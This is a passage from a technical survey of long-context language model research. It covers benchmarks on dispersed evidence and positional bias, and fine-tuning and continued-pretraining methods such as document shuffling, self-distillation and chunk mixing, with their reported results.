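Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how scattered evidence affects recent models on inputs that people might actually use. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, gathered 6,550 questions from 17 existing datasets into LURCH. The inputs have 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and Qin and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the text. They define the dispersion of the evidence as

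dispersion = irrelevant tokens between the first and last piece of evidence / all irrelevant tokens

Suppose an input of 100,000 tokens has two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, with 40,000 tokens between them. The other 99,000 tokens are irrelevant, so the dispersion is 40,000 / 99,000, or about 0.40. This is close to the median of 0.39 among the LURCH questions with evidence in more than one place.

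Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, using prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They fitted a regression that predicts the score from dispersion, input length, the share of the text that is evidence, and the number of dependent reasoning steps, with separate baselines for each dataset and model. The table gives the predicted change in points when one property rises from its 25th to 75th percentile within a dataset and the others stay fixed.

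| Property | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text that is evidence | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Input length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning steps | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

Dispersion has the smallest effect of the four, though its interval excludes zero and the estimate was negative for each model. Dispersion hurt more in longer inputs. The same increase in length lowered scores by 1.13 points when the evidence was close together and by 2.01 points when it was widely scattered, a difference of 0.88 points (interval 0.32 to 1.45). By these figures, the decline for dispersed evidence is about two points, although Qin and colleagues describe it as sharp. The comparison covers only the middle half of the lengths within each dataset, so the decline over the full range could be larger.

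Questions are harder when they combine several difficulties. Models scored 3.6 points above average on questions in the lowest third of the dataset for both dispersion and amount of evidence, and 2.9 points below average on those in the highest third for both. They did worst on questions that combined high dispersion with many reasoning steps, scoring 8.0 points below average. But 62% of those questions came from one dataset about scientific articles. Without that dataset, the extra drop from many reasoning steps at high dispersion shrank from 6.7 points to 0.8.

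*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou et al., 2026) tested models on 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents, which averaged 51 pages and included tables and figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78.9% correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 76.0% and GPT-5.4 62.7%. Accuracy dropped substantially as the largest gap between neighbouring evidence pages grew, and also as the evidence fell into more clusters. The number of evidence pages had a less regular effect.

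An experiment in the same study suggests that finding the right pages is not the main obstacle. Feng and colleagues gave four models the correct pages, then the correct regions on those pages, and finally the relevant facts in words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.1 points from the pages alone, and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B gained 11.6. The facts brought the largest gain for every model, raising Sonnet 4.6 to 92.0%. Sonnet's errors therefore came more from misreading tables, charts and text than from overlooking distant pages, while finding the pages was a larger part of the problem for Qwen.

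### Distance or location

Zhang and colleagues found that distance hardly matters, while LongPiBench, LURCH and DocScope found that scattered evidence is harder to use. The studies cover very different distances. Baker and colleagues count an average of 85 words per MuSiQue document, so Zhang and colleagues' whole input had about 1,500 words, and the two documents placed within the same third of it had at most about 340 words between them. At LongPiBench's widest spacing, neighbouring pieces of evidence are about 3,600 tokens apart. In LURCH, the first and last pieces are often tens of thousands of tokens apart. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore applies only to distances of up to a page or two.

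Their finding also can't explain LongPiBench's results. On the retrieval tasks, LongPiBench scores the share of the ten pieces that a model finds, so a model that misses one badly placed piece loses only a tenth of the full score. If location were all that mattered and a model did equally well at every location, spreading the pieces out should leave its score unchanged. But the larger models' scores fell.

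LongPiBench, however, changes the number of places a model has to find as well as the distance between them. When ten table rows are adjacent, a model that finds the first can read on to the next nine. Once irrelevant rows separate them, it has to find each one separately. This would explain why scores fell steeply at the first steps and slowly afterwards, because the number of places jumps to ten at once and then stays there while the distances keep growing. On this reading, most of the loss comes from the number of separate searches, and a smaller part comes from distance. DocScope's result for clusters also suggests this.

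LURCH and DocScope are also limited because they compare different questions. A question whose evidence spans forty pages may be harder for reasons unrelated to distance, for example because it compares two chapters that use different terms. Qin and colleagues adjust for length, amount of evidence and reasoning steps, but their regression has no term for where the evidence is. Highly dispersed evidence is more likely to fall in parts of the input that the model reads badly, so location could explain part of the dispersion effect. They describe their results as associations and suggest varying the surrounding text while keeping the evidence fixed. Tian, Baker, Zhang and their colleagues moved passages while keeping the question the same, which is stronger evidence of cause, but they used older or smaller models and at most 32,000 tokens.

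Large current models probably have little positional bias left when the evidence is in a single passage, but probably still score lower when it is scattered, perhaps by one or two points in typical cases and by more when a task is hard in other ways. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Qin and colleagues list as accepting up to a million tokens, so the remaining loss may already be smaller in the top models.

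An experiment could place two needed passages at any two of five points in a 128,000-token input: the start, one quarter, the middle, three quarters and the end. This would separate the effect of the distance between the passages from the effect of their locations. All ten pairs of points would use the same questions and the same distractors in the same order. In a second series, one passage would stay next to the question while the other moved through the five points, to measure how well the model uses each location alone. Runs with no documents would give the floor for performance, and runs with only the two passages would give the ceiling.

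In a model with a U-shaped curve, the most informative pair of positions is the start and the end. If only location matters, this pair should score highest, because the model does well at both positions. If distance matters, the pair should score clearly below what the two positions score on their own. Pairs of neighbouring points provide a second check, since they are always 32,000 tokens apart while their location changes.

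Such a test needs many questions, because the effects are probably small. If two arrangements give different outcomes on 15% of questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.15/n), which is 1.2 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 0.6 for 4,000. At 4,000 questions, the ten pairs would take about five billion input tokens per model, and running each model with and without thinking would double that.

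## Whether shuffling documents in fine-tuning corrects the bias

Fine-tuning on shuffled documents raises accuracy at the positions where models perform worst. The evidence comes from open models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly with inputs of 10 to 30 short documents. Ma and colleagues make the fullest case for shuffling, with a theory of how models learn positional bias from fine-tuning data, tests of that theory and a training recipe based on it.

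### Why the ideal reader ignores order

A training example has a question q and K documents, x₁ to x_K, in K slots, and one of the documents contains the answer y. Fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The lowest possible cross-entropy belongs to a model, here called the ideal reader, that gives every answer its true probability in the training data:

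p*(y | q, x) = r₁·p(y | q, x₁) + … + r_K·p(y | q, x_K)

Here rⱼ is the probability that slot j has the answer document, given the question and the whole input. The ideal reader works out what each document alone implies about the answer and weights the result by rⱼ. The formula assumes that the answer depends on a single document.

Position can affect the ideal reader only through the weights. By Bayes' rule, each weight is proportional to a product:

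rⱼ ∝ π(j) · F₁(xⱼ) · G(others | j)

π(j) is the share of training examples with the answer document in slot j. F₁(xⱼ) is the probability that an answer document for this question has the text xⱼ. G is the probability that the distractors are the remaining documents, in the order in which they appear.

Suppose the trainer puts the answer document in a uniformly random slot and shuffles the distractors. Then π(j) is 1/K everywhere, F₁ depends only on the text, and G depends only on which documents are distractors, not on their order. Swapping two documents also swaps their weights, so the sum for p* has the same terms in a different order. The ideal reader therefore gives the same answer whatever order the documents are in, and its accuracy doesn't depend on where the answer document is.

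### When position becomes evidence

When the distractors stay in search order, with the most answer-like passages first, position becomes evidence, as Ma and colleagues prove. If the distractors are independent of each other but their typical content depends on the slot, the weights satisfy

log rⱼ = log π(j) + log [F₁(xⱼ) / F₀,ⱼ(xⱼ)] + constant

where F₀,ⱼ(x) is the probability that a distractor in slot j has the text x. The ratio in brackets compares how well the text fits an answer document with how well it fits a distractor in that slot.

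As an invented example, suppose a distractor looks answer-like with probability 0.6 in slot 1 and 0.2 in slot 3, while an answer document looks answer-like with probability 0.9 in any slot. The ratio of the answer's probability to the distractor's is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in slot 1 and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in slot 3. If an input has answer-like texts in both slots and π is equal for the two, the ideal reader weights them in proportion to these ratios, giving 25% to slot 1 and 75% to slot 3.

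This discount is correct for the training data. An answer in slot 1 with an answer-like distractor in slot 3 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the opposite arrangement has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so in these cases the answer is in slot 3 three times out of four. But if a user sorts documents by date, the model still discounts the first one for no good reason. If the trainer had shuffled the distractors, the two texts would have had equal weights.

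The answer document also tends to rank high in real search results. In Ma and colleagues' test data, it came first for about 40% of questions. This raises π for early slots and works against the discount. If the answer were three times as likely to be in slot 1 as in slot 3, the weights in the example would be 3 × 1.5 and 1 × 4.5, and the two effects would cancel. Training on raw search results could therefore teach a bias in either direction, depending on the search engine.

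These results apply to a model that has fully learned its training distribution, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and changes them in a few hundred steps. The small networks that Wu and colleagues trained on balanced data still favoured early items, so the theory identifies the target of training but doesn't predict how close a model will come to it.

### Rearranging the training documents

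The theory predicts which way each arrangement of the training data should tilt the accuracy curve. Ma and colleagues tested this on Vicuna-7B by changing only the arrangement, keeping the questions, target answers and number of trained parameters the same. For each version, they subtracted accuracy at the last position from accuracy at the first and compared the result with that from training on fully shuffled inputs.

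| Training inputs | Predicted effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors in search order, most answer-like first | Tilt towards the end | Tilt towards the end, lower first position |
| Answer document only in slots 11 to 20 | Tilt towards the end | Strongest tilt of all |
| Distractors in reverse search order | Tilt towards the beginning | Tilt towards the beginning |
| Search order, with the dataset's reference answers as targets | Tilt towards the end | Tilt towards the end, lower first position |

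All four predictions held under both scoring methods. On separate test questions, the models trained on search-ordered inputs were 4.1 or 4.9 points less accurate at the first position than the model before training, depending on the target answers. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning data can cause positional bias, because every run used the same architecture and the direction of the bias depended on the data, but they come from one model with 7 billion parameters.

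Experiments on dense retrievers, a different kind of model, provide independent support. These models turn a query and each document into vectors and rank the documents by similarity, and they can favour documents whose relevant sentence comes early or late. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) fine-tuned eight retrievers with varied architectures on data with controlled answer positions. Their bias followed the answer positions in the training data. Training on balanced positions cut the models' sensitivity to position by 56 to 87% while keeping average retrieval quality competitive, although some model-specific tendencies remained.

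### The recipe and its results

Ma and colleagues turned the theory into a method called Exchangeable Self-Distillation (ExSD). Each training input contains one passage with the answer and 19 distractors that a keyword search returned for the same question, all in random order. The target is the answer the model gives when it reads only the answer passage. Vicuna-7B answered 2,287 of 3,000 questions correctly this way, and the standard recipe discards the rest. Training then adjusts a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the frozen weights, with 0.25% as many parameters as the model. The targets are the model's own answers, so they teach it no new facts or style, and training can focus on teaching it to find the right passage.

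The table gives the results for Vicuna-7B with twenty documents. Ma and colleagues made their design decisions using 452 development questions and ran the 735 test questions once, at the end.

| Place of answer document | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, before | 62.8 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
| Development, after | 58.4 | 61.5 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 58.4 |
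| Test, before | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 46.7 |
| Test, after | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 60.7 | 55.1 |

Mean accuracy rose by 8.7 points on both question sets, and worst-position accuracy rose by 7.1 and 8.4 points. Accuracy at the first position fell by 4.4 points on the development questions, a significant drop, and by 2.9 points on the test questions, which is within the noise. The dip in the middle disappeared, and accuracy now rises from the first position to the last. On the development questions, the difference between the best and worst positions grew from 12.2 points to 15.5. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to the way Vicuna's position encoding handles distance.

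They applied the same recipe to five other models. The next table gives the change in points with twenty documents on the development questions.

| Model | Mean | Worst position | First position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | +8.7 | +7.1 | −4.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, 16,000-token version | +6.5 | +11.7 | −6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +6.5 | +9.1 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.4 | +10.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +5.8 | +8.2 | +1.8 |
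| Qwen2.5-32B | +4.5 | +5.3 | +0.9 |

All the gains in mean and worst-position accuracy are significant. At the first position, only the two Vicuna models' losses and Qwen2.5-7B's gain are significant. Among Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters, the gains shrink as model size increases, as expected if larger models have less bias to correct. Qwen2.5-7B's worst-position accuracy also rose by 15.0 points on prompts with 30 documents, which is more documents than its training prompts contained.

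Qwen2.5-7B improved at every position, including the first, where it had been strongest. Part of its gain must therefore come from something other than improving at its weak positions, probably from getting better at telling an answer from a similar-looking distractor.

Changes inside the model suggest that the training compensates for the architecture's effects more than it removes them. Ma and colleagues took the 20 heads that attend most to the answer document and split their scores for each document into a part that depends on its slot and a part that depends on its content. After training, the ratio of the slot part to the content part fell from 1.15 to 0.72, but the extra attention that the causal mask gives early tokens did not change. Training only the matrices that produce value vectors and outputs worked as well as the full recipe, while training only the query and key matrices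 worked less well. The heads still match queries to keys by the same rule, but they receive better inputs from earlier layers.

### How much the shuffling itself contributes

Any fine-tuning on questions with twenty documents gives a model practice at the task, so a comparison with the model before fine-tuning overstates the effect of shuffling. Ma and colleagues therefore trained Vicuna-7B in several other ways on comparable data. The table gives accuracy on the development questions. "Middle" is the average accuracy at positions 5, 10 and 15.

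| Training | First | Middle | Last | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
| Reference answers, search order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 63.4 | 53.3 |
| Reference answers, search order, attention supervision | 46.7 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 | 46.7 |
| Reference answers, shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Pos2Distill | 60.4 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 52.7 |
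| CORD | 52.9 | 66.5 | 69.7 | 64.4 | 52.9 |
| ExSD | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 58.4 |

The two plain fine-tuning runs differ only in the order of the distractors. Training on search-ordered inputs raised the mean score by 6.8 points over the untrained model, and shuffling added another 1.2. The score at the worst position rose by only 2 points with search-ordered training but by 10.9 with shuffling. Shuffling mainly helped at the first position, where search-ordered training had hurt performance.

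Attention supervision adds a penalty that pushes two of the layers to attend more to the answer document. It raised the heads' attention to that document three times as much as ExSD did, but mean accuracy did not differ significantly from ExSD's, and worst-position accuracy was 11.7 points lower on both question sets. This run also used search-ordered inputs, so part of its accuracy loss at the first position probably comes from the order. Still, the result suggests that more attention to the answer document is not enough for the model to answer correctly.

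On Vicuna-7B, plain fine-tuning on shuffled inputs did as well as ExSD. ExSD's mean was 0.7 points higher on the development questions (95% interval −2.3 to +3.7) and 2.0 points higher on the test questions (−0.6 to +4.6), but at its worst position it scored 3.8 and 0.7 points lower. None of these differences is significant, and plain fine-tuning produced the flattest curve across positions of all the methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own answers gave a mean 3.3 to 4.7 points higher than training on the reference answers. The reference answers in this dataset are about two words long, which may be further from Qwen's usual style than from Vicuna's.

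ExSD also works without reference answers. When Ma and colleagues skipped the correctness check, about a quarter of the targets were wrong, but Vicuna's mean fell only from 65.3 to 64.6, which is not significant. Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 2.7 points but stayed well above the untrained model. Training still requires knowing which document contains the answer.

### Shuffling without losing a useful ranking

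Full shuffling has a drawback if the user's documents will always come ranked by a good search engine, because the order is then useful information that the model should use. *CORD* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied this case with Phi-3 3B, a small Microsoft model, on MS MARCO, a question set whose passages come ranked by an industrial search system. Training the model to make the same predictions for the given order and a random one lowered its score, measured by word overlap with a reference answer, from 41.34 to 36.87.

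The shuffled copies do not seem to have caused this loss. Training on the given order alone gave 41.81, while training on both orders with the reference answer as the only target gave 44.52. The harm more likely came from an added penalty for differences between the predictions for the two orders, which pulls the good predictions from ranked input towards the worse ones from random input.

CORD, Lee and colleagues' method, keeps this penalty but limits the shuffling. For each question, it shuffles all the documents in one version and only the lower-ranked half in another, then uses the version for which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. CORD raised the score on MS MARCO to 44.74, barely above plain training on both orders. On HotpotQA, whose questions need two documents, it raised exact-match accuracy from 58.62 to 63.55.

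Ma and colleagues found nearly the same mean accuracy for CORD and ExSD. On Vicuna-7B, ExSD scored 0.9 points higher on the development questions and CORD scored 0.2 points higher on the test questions, but neither difference was significant. CORD was much weaker at the first position, so ExSD's worst-position accuracy was significantly higher, by 5.5 and 7.6 points respectively. This fits the theory, because CORD always trains on one input with ranked distractors and so keeps teaching the model to discount early positions. On Qwen2.5-7B, ExSD's worst-position advantage was significant with 20 and 30 documents but not with 10, and the means again did not differ significantly.

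Ma and colleagues also tested documents in the order a real search engine returned them. ExSD raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 4.0 to 5.5 points, and accuracy did not fall significantly on questions whose answer document already ranked first. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the gains ranged from 0 to 4 points. These comparisons are with models without this fine-tuning, so they don't show whether a model trained to use the ranking would have done better still.

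Other work on answering from search results supports this, but in less detail. *OpenDecoder* (2026) found that reversing the search order in training, which puts the best-ranked passage next to the question, worked better than keeping the original order, and it recommends shuffling to reduce position bias. *Stable-RAG* (2026) trains a model to prefer answers that don't change with document order. With Llama 3 8B, it scored higher than the methods it was compared with on three question sets, in both the original and a shuffled order.

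### Teaching weak positions from strong ones

Pos2Distill, the method in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), trains a model on its own predictions from slot 1, where it performs best. The model first answers with the answer document in slot 1. The method then moves the document to several other slots and trains the model to give each word of that answer the same probabilities as before. The loss gives more weight to positions where the predictions differ most, and another term protects accuracy at slot 1.

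With twenty documents, Mistral-7B's mean accuracy rose from 64.8% to 71.1%, and accuracy across the five tested positions ranged from 70.5% to 73.3% afterward. Accuracy at the first position fell by 2 points. The method also narrowed the gap between positions in larger models. For Qwen2.5-32B with 30 documents, the gap between the best and worst positions fell from 7.0 to 3.8 points on one question set and from 7.2 to 2.6 on another.

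Ma and colleagues got much smaller gains from Pos2Distill. Their version raised the mean by only 0.8 points, as the table of Vicuna results shows, and ExSD beat it significantly on the mean and the worst position in all five settings compared, on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. But they reimplemented Pos2Distill with ExSD's adapter and number of training steps, and with one alternative slot per question, while Wang and colleagues recommend four to six. A run with four slots and a quarter as many questions did no better, at 57.2%. The comparison shows that ExSD makes better use of a small, fixed budget on these two models, but the original results suggest that Pos2Distill can produce much larger gains under its own settings. Ma and colleagues also trained each rival method only once, so their intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs.

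ExSD could have an advantage because its teacher's input contains no distractors. Pos2Distill's teacher is given the answer document together with 19 distractors, so it can pass on mistakes that they cause.

### Earlier recipes at a larger scale

Training on varied answer positions predates these methods. In *Never Lost in the Middle*, He, Pan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Ziya2, a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters, on about 90,000 examples. They shuffled the documents in half of the question-answering data. Most of the distractors came from a search engine and so resembled the answer. The model was also trained to repeat the question and list the numbers of the relevant documents before answering.

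The trained model found a passage among twenty with about 99% accuracy at all five tested positions. On Chinese questions with several documents, shuffling the first ten documents lowered its score by 3.7 points and another model's by 17.3. These scores measure word overlap with a reference answer.

| Training | Questions with several documents | Passage retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.6 | 98.5 |
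| Without repeating the question | 38.8 | 98.0 |
| Without repeating the question or listing documents | 37.8 | 1.3 |
| Earlier general fine-tuning only | 8.7 | 7.5 |

On multi-document questions, most of the gain remained when the model only had to answer. On passage retrieval, the whole gain depended on the format, as expected, since listing the relevant documents is almost the same task. So varying the positions alone did not teach the model to locate a passage in a new kind of task. The table has no run with the documents in a fixed order, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling.

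An, Ma and colleagues (2024, *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*) extended the idea to inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Their method, IN2 training, cuts news articles into 128-token segments, has GPT-4-Turbo write a question about one of them, and puts that segment at a random position among segments from other articles. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1.1 million such examples, plus 300,000 that needed two or more segments and 350,000 short or general ones.

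They tested the fine-tuned model on inputs of about 32,000 tokens, with tasks that required finding a sentence in a set of abstracts, the name of a function in code, or an entry in a database. Average accuracy rose from 47.3% to 85.9%, and the gap between the best and worst positions fell from 56.2 points to 13.9. Training on a fifth of the data left a gap of 23.6 points. The full training run took about 300 GPU days, compared with 51 minutes on one GPU for ExSD on Vicuna-7B. However, the full run used inputs up to about ten times as long.

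Training data cannot correct the bias in every case. Even after IN2 training, a version of the model that lets each token attend only to the previous 4,000 tokens became sharply less accurate once the answer was further than that from the question.

### Reranking, where random shuffling falls short

In listwise reranking, a model reads a list of passages and returns them in order of relevance. Position matters even more here because every passage competes with every other one. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, fine-tuned Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to rerank twenty passages at a time. They compared training on lists in search order, randomly shuffled lists, and lists shuffled once and then rotated in groups so that each passage appeared equally often in different parts of the list. They also tried changing the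 loss to give more weight to moves the model rarely makes, such as moving a passage from the end of the list to the top.

The table gives the average NDCG@10 over ten datasets, which scores the ten passages the model ranks highest (100 is a perfect ranking). The test lists were either in search order or shuffled.

| Training lists | Test in search order | Test shuffled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search order | 50.2 | 40.3 | 9.9 |
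| Random shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| Rotation | 51.9 | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| Rotation and corrected loss | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |

Training with random shuffling removed most of the performance lost when the list was shuffled, and rotation removed the rest. Qiao and colleagues also moved the relevant passage through all twenty slots. The model trained with random shuffling still got worse towards the end of the list, though less than the one trained on search order, and performance varied least with rotation. But the full method did worse than some rival rerankers when the relevant passage was among the first three or four, which resembles the loss at the first position in Vicuna-7B.

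The bias that remains after random shuffling could come from the architecture, which Qiao and colleagues name as one of two sources of bias, along with the data. It could also come from the data in a way that Ma and colleagues' theory covers. If a trainer adds shuffled lists to the ranked ones instead of replacing them, position still carries some information about relevance, and the ideal reranker should still use it. Random shuffling also places any one passage in some parts of the list more often than in others by chance, which rotation prevents. Random order therefore doesn't guarantee balanced positions, at least when each query appears only a few times.

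### Answers that need several distant passages

Almost all of this evidence concerns questions with a single answer document. The theory extends beyond the formula with one answer slot. If the trainer shuffles all the documents together, every order is equally likely in the training data, so the best possible prediction can't depend on the order, however many documents the answer needs. But ExSD trains only on answers from one document, so a model could learn to ignore the other documents once it has found a good match.

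Results are mixed on questions that need several documents. On the MuSiQue questions of one long-document benchmark, ExSD lowered Vicuna-7B's score by 4.8 points (interval −7.4 to −2.1) and Qwen2.5-7B's by a non-significant 2.0. On another benchmark's version of MuSiQue, Vicuna-7B rose from 6.5 to 7.4 and Qwen2.5-7B from 30.2 to 31.7. Neither test varied where the needed documents appeared. One would expect better worst-position accuracy to help somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues found that when a question needs two documents, accuracy falls close to the level of the worse-placed one.

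Wang and colleagues trained directly for questions that need two documents. They had the model write out its reasoning with the needed documents in the last two slots, which they treated as the best places based on the results of Baker and colleagues. They then moved the documents to four other pairs of slots and trained the model to reproduce that reasoning. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MuSiQue questions that need two documents. LongFaith, a rival method, also trains on written-out reasoning but does not teach the model to reason the same way when the documents are arranged differently.

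| Training | Adjacent | Separated | Separated, in reverse order | Best minus worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 29.4 | 30.7 | 11.6 |
| LongFaith | 48.6 | 44.9 | 43.2 | 9.3 |
| Pos2Distill for two documents | 50.3 | 47.4 | 47.2 | 4.8 |

Training on reasoning alone accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while varying the arrangement of documents seems to account for the smaller differences between arrangements. The advantage of adjacent documents over separated ones fell from 6.1 points to 2.9. In Qwen2.5-32B, the difference between the best and worst arrangements fell from 9.0 points to 4.9. But the two methods used different training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position.

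Training on questions with one answer document carries over only partly to questions that need several. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B with each version of Pos2Distill on the same amount of data. The version for one document raised the model's score on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several documents, by 3.3 points. The version for two documents raised it by 7.1 points, from 41.8 to 48.9.

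The separated documents in these tests were at most eight slots apart, with about 600 words of other text between them. Only IN2 trained on much larger gaps, because it shuffled the segments for its 300,000 harder questions together with all the others, up to 32,000 tokens. The fine-tuned model improved more on questions that combine several documents than on most other tasks. Its score rose from 20.8 to 39.0 on MuSiQue and from 42.4 to 62.1 on HotpotQA, compared with a rise from 23.5 to 26.9 on questions about a single long story. An and colleagues did not train a version without the harder questions or measure accuracy against the distance between segments, so the gain may come mostly from better retrieval of each piece. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the needed passages side by side at a random place and the other with them scattered, then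 test both on gaps of thousands of tokens at matched locations.

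## Whether shuffling chunks or shifting position indices helps

Shuffling documents in fine-tuning works only when the trainer has questions and knows which document answers each one. Continued pretraining needs neither, so trainers can shuffle chunks or shift position indices in any text. Both approaches can raise scores on long inputs, provided most tokens keep their usual neighbours.

### Cutting and mixing documents

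In *Untie the Knots*, Tian and colleagues rearrange each 128,000-token training sequence in five steps:

1. The trainer cuts each document with a probability of 30% or 80%, depending on the run, and picks the cutting points at random.
2. Each piece starts with a label made of random characters.
3. Matching markers ("knots") go on both sides of every cut, one where the text breaks off and one where it resumes.
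4. The trainer mixes the pieces of all the documents, but the pieces of any one document stay in their original order.
5. After a document's last piece, a special token prompts the model to list the labels of all that document's pieces.

The model then trains on ordinary next-token prediction, except that the markers don't count in the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write them. The model has to find where a document broke off to resume it, and has to find every earlier piece to list the labels.

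Cutting a short document into chunks and scattering them can put its parts far apart. If the two halves of a 4,000-token document land at random places in a 128,000-token sequence, they are about 43,000 tokens apart on average. But the longest distances stay as rare as in a book that fills the sequence, and only about 6% of such pairs are more than 96,000 tokens apart. Tian and colleagues noticed this and also trained on 192,000-token sequences, which raises the share to about 25%. After one billion tokens, training on the longer sequences scored as well on 128,000-token inputs as ordinary training did after 20 billion, but by 20 billion it had lost most of its advantage over the same method with 128,000-token sequences.

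The table gives average RULER scores by input length for several ways of extending Qwen2-7B's context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each training run used 20 billion tokens. The model without further training needed a special inference method beyond 32,000 tokens.

| Further training | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 73.2 | 65.2 |
| Ordinary text | 78.9 | 75.2 | 65.9 |
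| Five times as many long documents | 80.7 | 76.4 | 67.4 |
| Two pieces per document, in a fixed alternating pattern | 80.5 | 76.3 | 71.0 |
| Attention blocked between documents | 80.4 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| 30% synthetic long tasks | 83.2 | 80.5 | 72.7 |
| Untie the Knots | 80.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 |

The advantage over ordinary text was 9.1 points at the full length and 1.6 at 32,000 tokens. The larger, 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 also improved, from 78.0 to 84.5 at 128,000 tokens, but the only comparison here is with the model before training. On a benchmark of questions about real texts of that length, the 7B model's score rose from 35.4 to 39.0 for questions that need one passage and from 14.8 to 19.3 for questions that need several.

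Most of the gain comes from the mixing. With 80% of documents cut, the score was 74.3 without the label-listing task and 75.0 with it. Putting a document's pieces in random order lowered the score to 73.0. Nearly all of that loss was on tasks that ask for the most frequent words in a text, where the score fell from 29.9 to 17.4, while retrieval stayed at about 90. Cutting everything into 1,000-token pieces gave only 68.9. Differences of a point or two could be chance. Tian and colleagues did not vary the position of the needed passage, so the results show better use of distant text but not whether accuracy came to depend less on position.

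### Shuffling useful text among lookalikes

A model doesn't always need the earlier half of a cut document, because the text just before a token is usually enough to predict it. Later methods therefore select the text that they shuffle. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EntropyLong*, look for places where distant text would help. A model reads a document, and they mark the tokens where its entropy, a measure of how spread out its predictions are, is unusually high for that document. A retrieval system then finds passages that resemble the words around each marked token. They put each passage in front of the document and keep it only if it makes the model much more certain:

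(entropy without the passage − entropy with it) / entropy without it > 0.4

If the entropy falls from 5 to 2.5, for example, the relative reduction is 0.5 and the passage is kept. The kept passages go before the document in random order, which Jia and colleagues found to work better than following the order of the tokens they help predict. They trained Llama 3 8B on four billion tokens of this data and compared it with models trained on the same amount from two other methods. At 128,000 tokens, their model scored 81.3 on RULER. A method that joins documents on similar topics scored 60.1, so a shared topic alone is a poor guide to which documents make useful training data.

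Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLong*, made two changes. They repeat the search at each of four training stages with the current version of the model, because passages that helped the original model soon become too easy. They also add misleading chunks. For each useful passage, the retrieval system finds the passages most similar to it, and these fill the rest of the sequence. The training sequence is then

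[useful and misleading chunks, all shuffled together] + target document

The target document stays whole and comes last. To predict its uncertain tokens, the model has to find the few helpful chunks among many similar ones. Because a chunk's position carries no information about whether it helps, a perfect learner would ignore the order of the chunks, according to Ma and colleagues' theory.

On Qwen2.5-3B, trained on four billion tokens, PolicyLong scored 66.0 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 63.5 for EntropyLong and 63.2 for the model before training. On Olmo 3 7B, trained on 50 billion tokens, it scored 72.7 against 68.7 for EntropyLong. Adding only misleading chunks to EntropyLong gave the largest gain of any single change, raising the average score for 64,000 and 128,000 tokens from 66.7 to 67.5. The full method reached 68.5. Every version tested shuffled its chunks, so the results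 don't isolate the effect of order, and they don't include accuracy by position.

### Blocking attention between documents

*Olmo 3*, by contrast, lets each token attend only to its own document when extending the model's context to 65,536 tokens. The paper explains that signals from other documents can distract the model, create spurious attention patterns and weaken its long-range performance.

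Developers differ on whether to mask attention between documents packed into the same sequence. According to Freeburg, Llama 3's developers found that such masks had little effect in standard pretraining but mattered in continued pretraining on very long sequences, whereas DeepSeek-V3's developers don't use them. *KORMo* (2025), the report on a Korean open model, gives an average score of 44.5 with the mask and 43.4 without it. *UltraLLaDA* (2025), which extends a model that doesn't generate text strictly from left to right, identifies interference between documents as a key difficulty and tries either a mask or a special token at each boundary.

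The mask reduces the model's practice at long distances. In the long-context stage of the 7B Olmo model, 33 billion of the 50 billion tokens come from 79 million documents that average about 420 tokens. Only the remaining third, scientific papers of up to 64,000 tokens, gives practice at long range.

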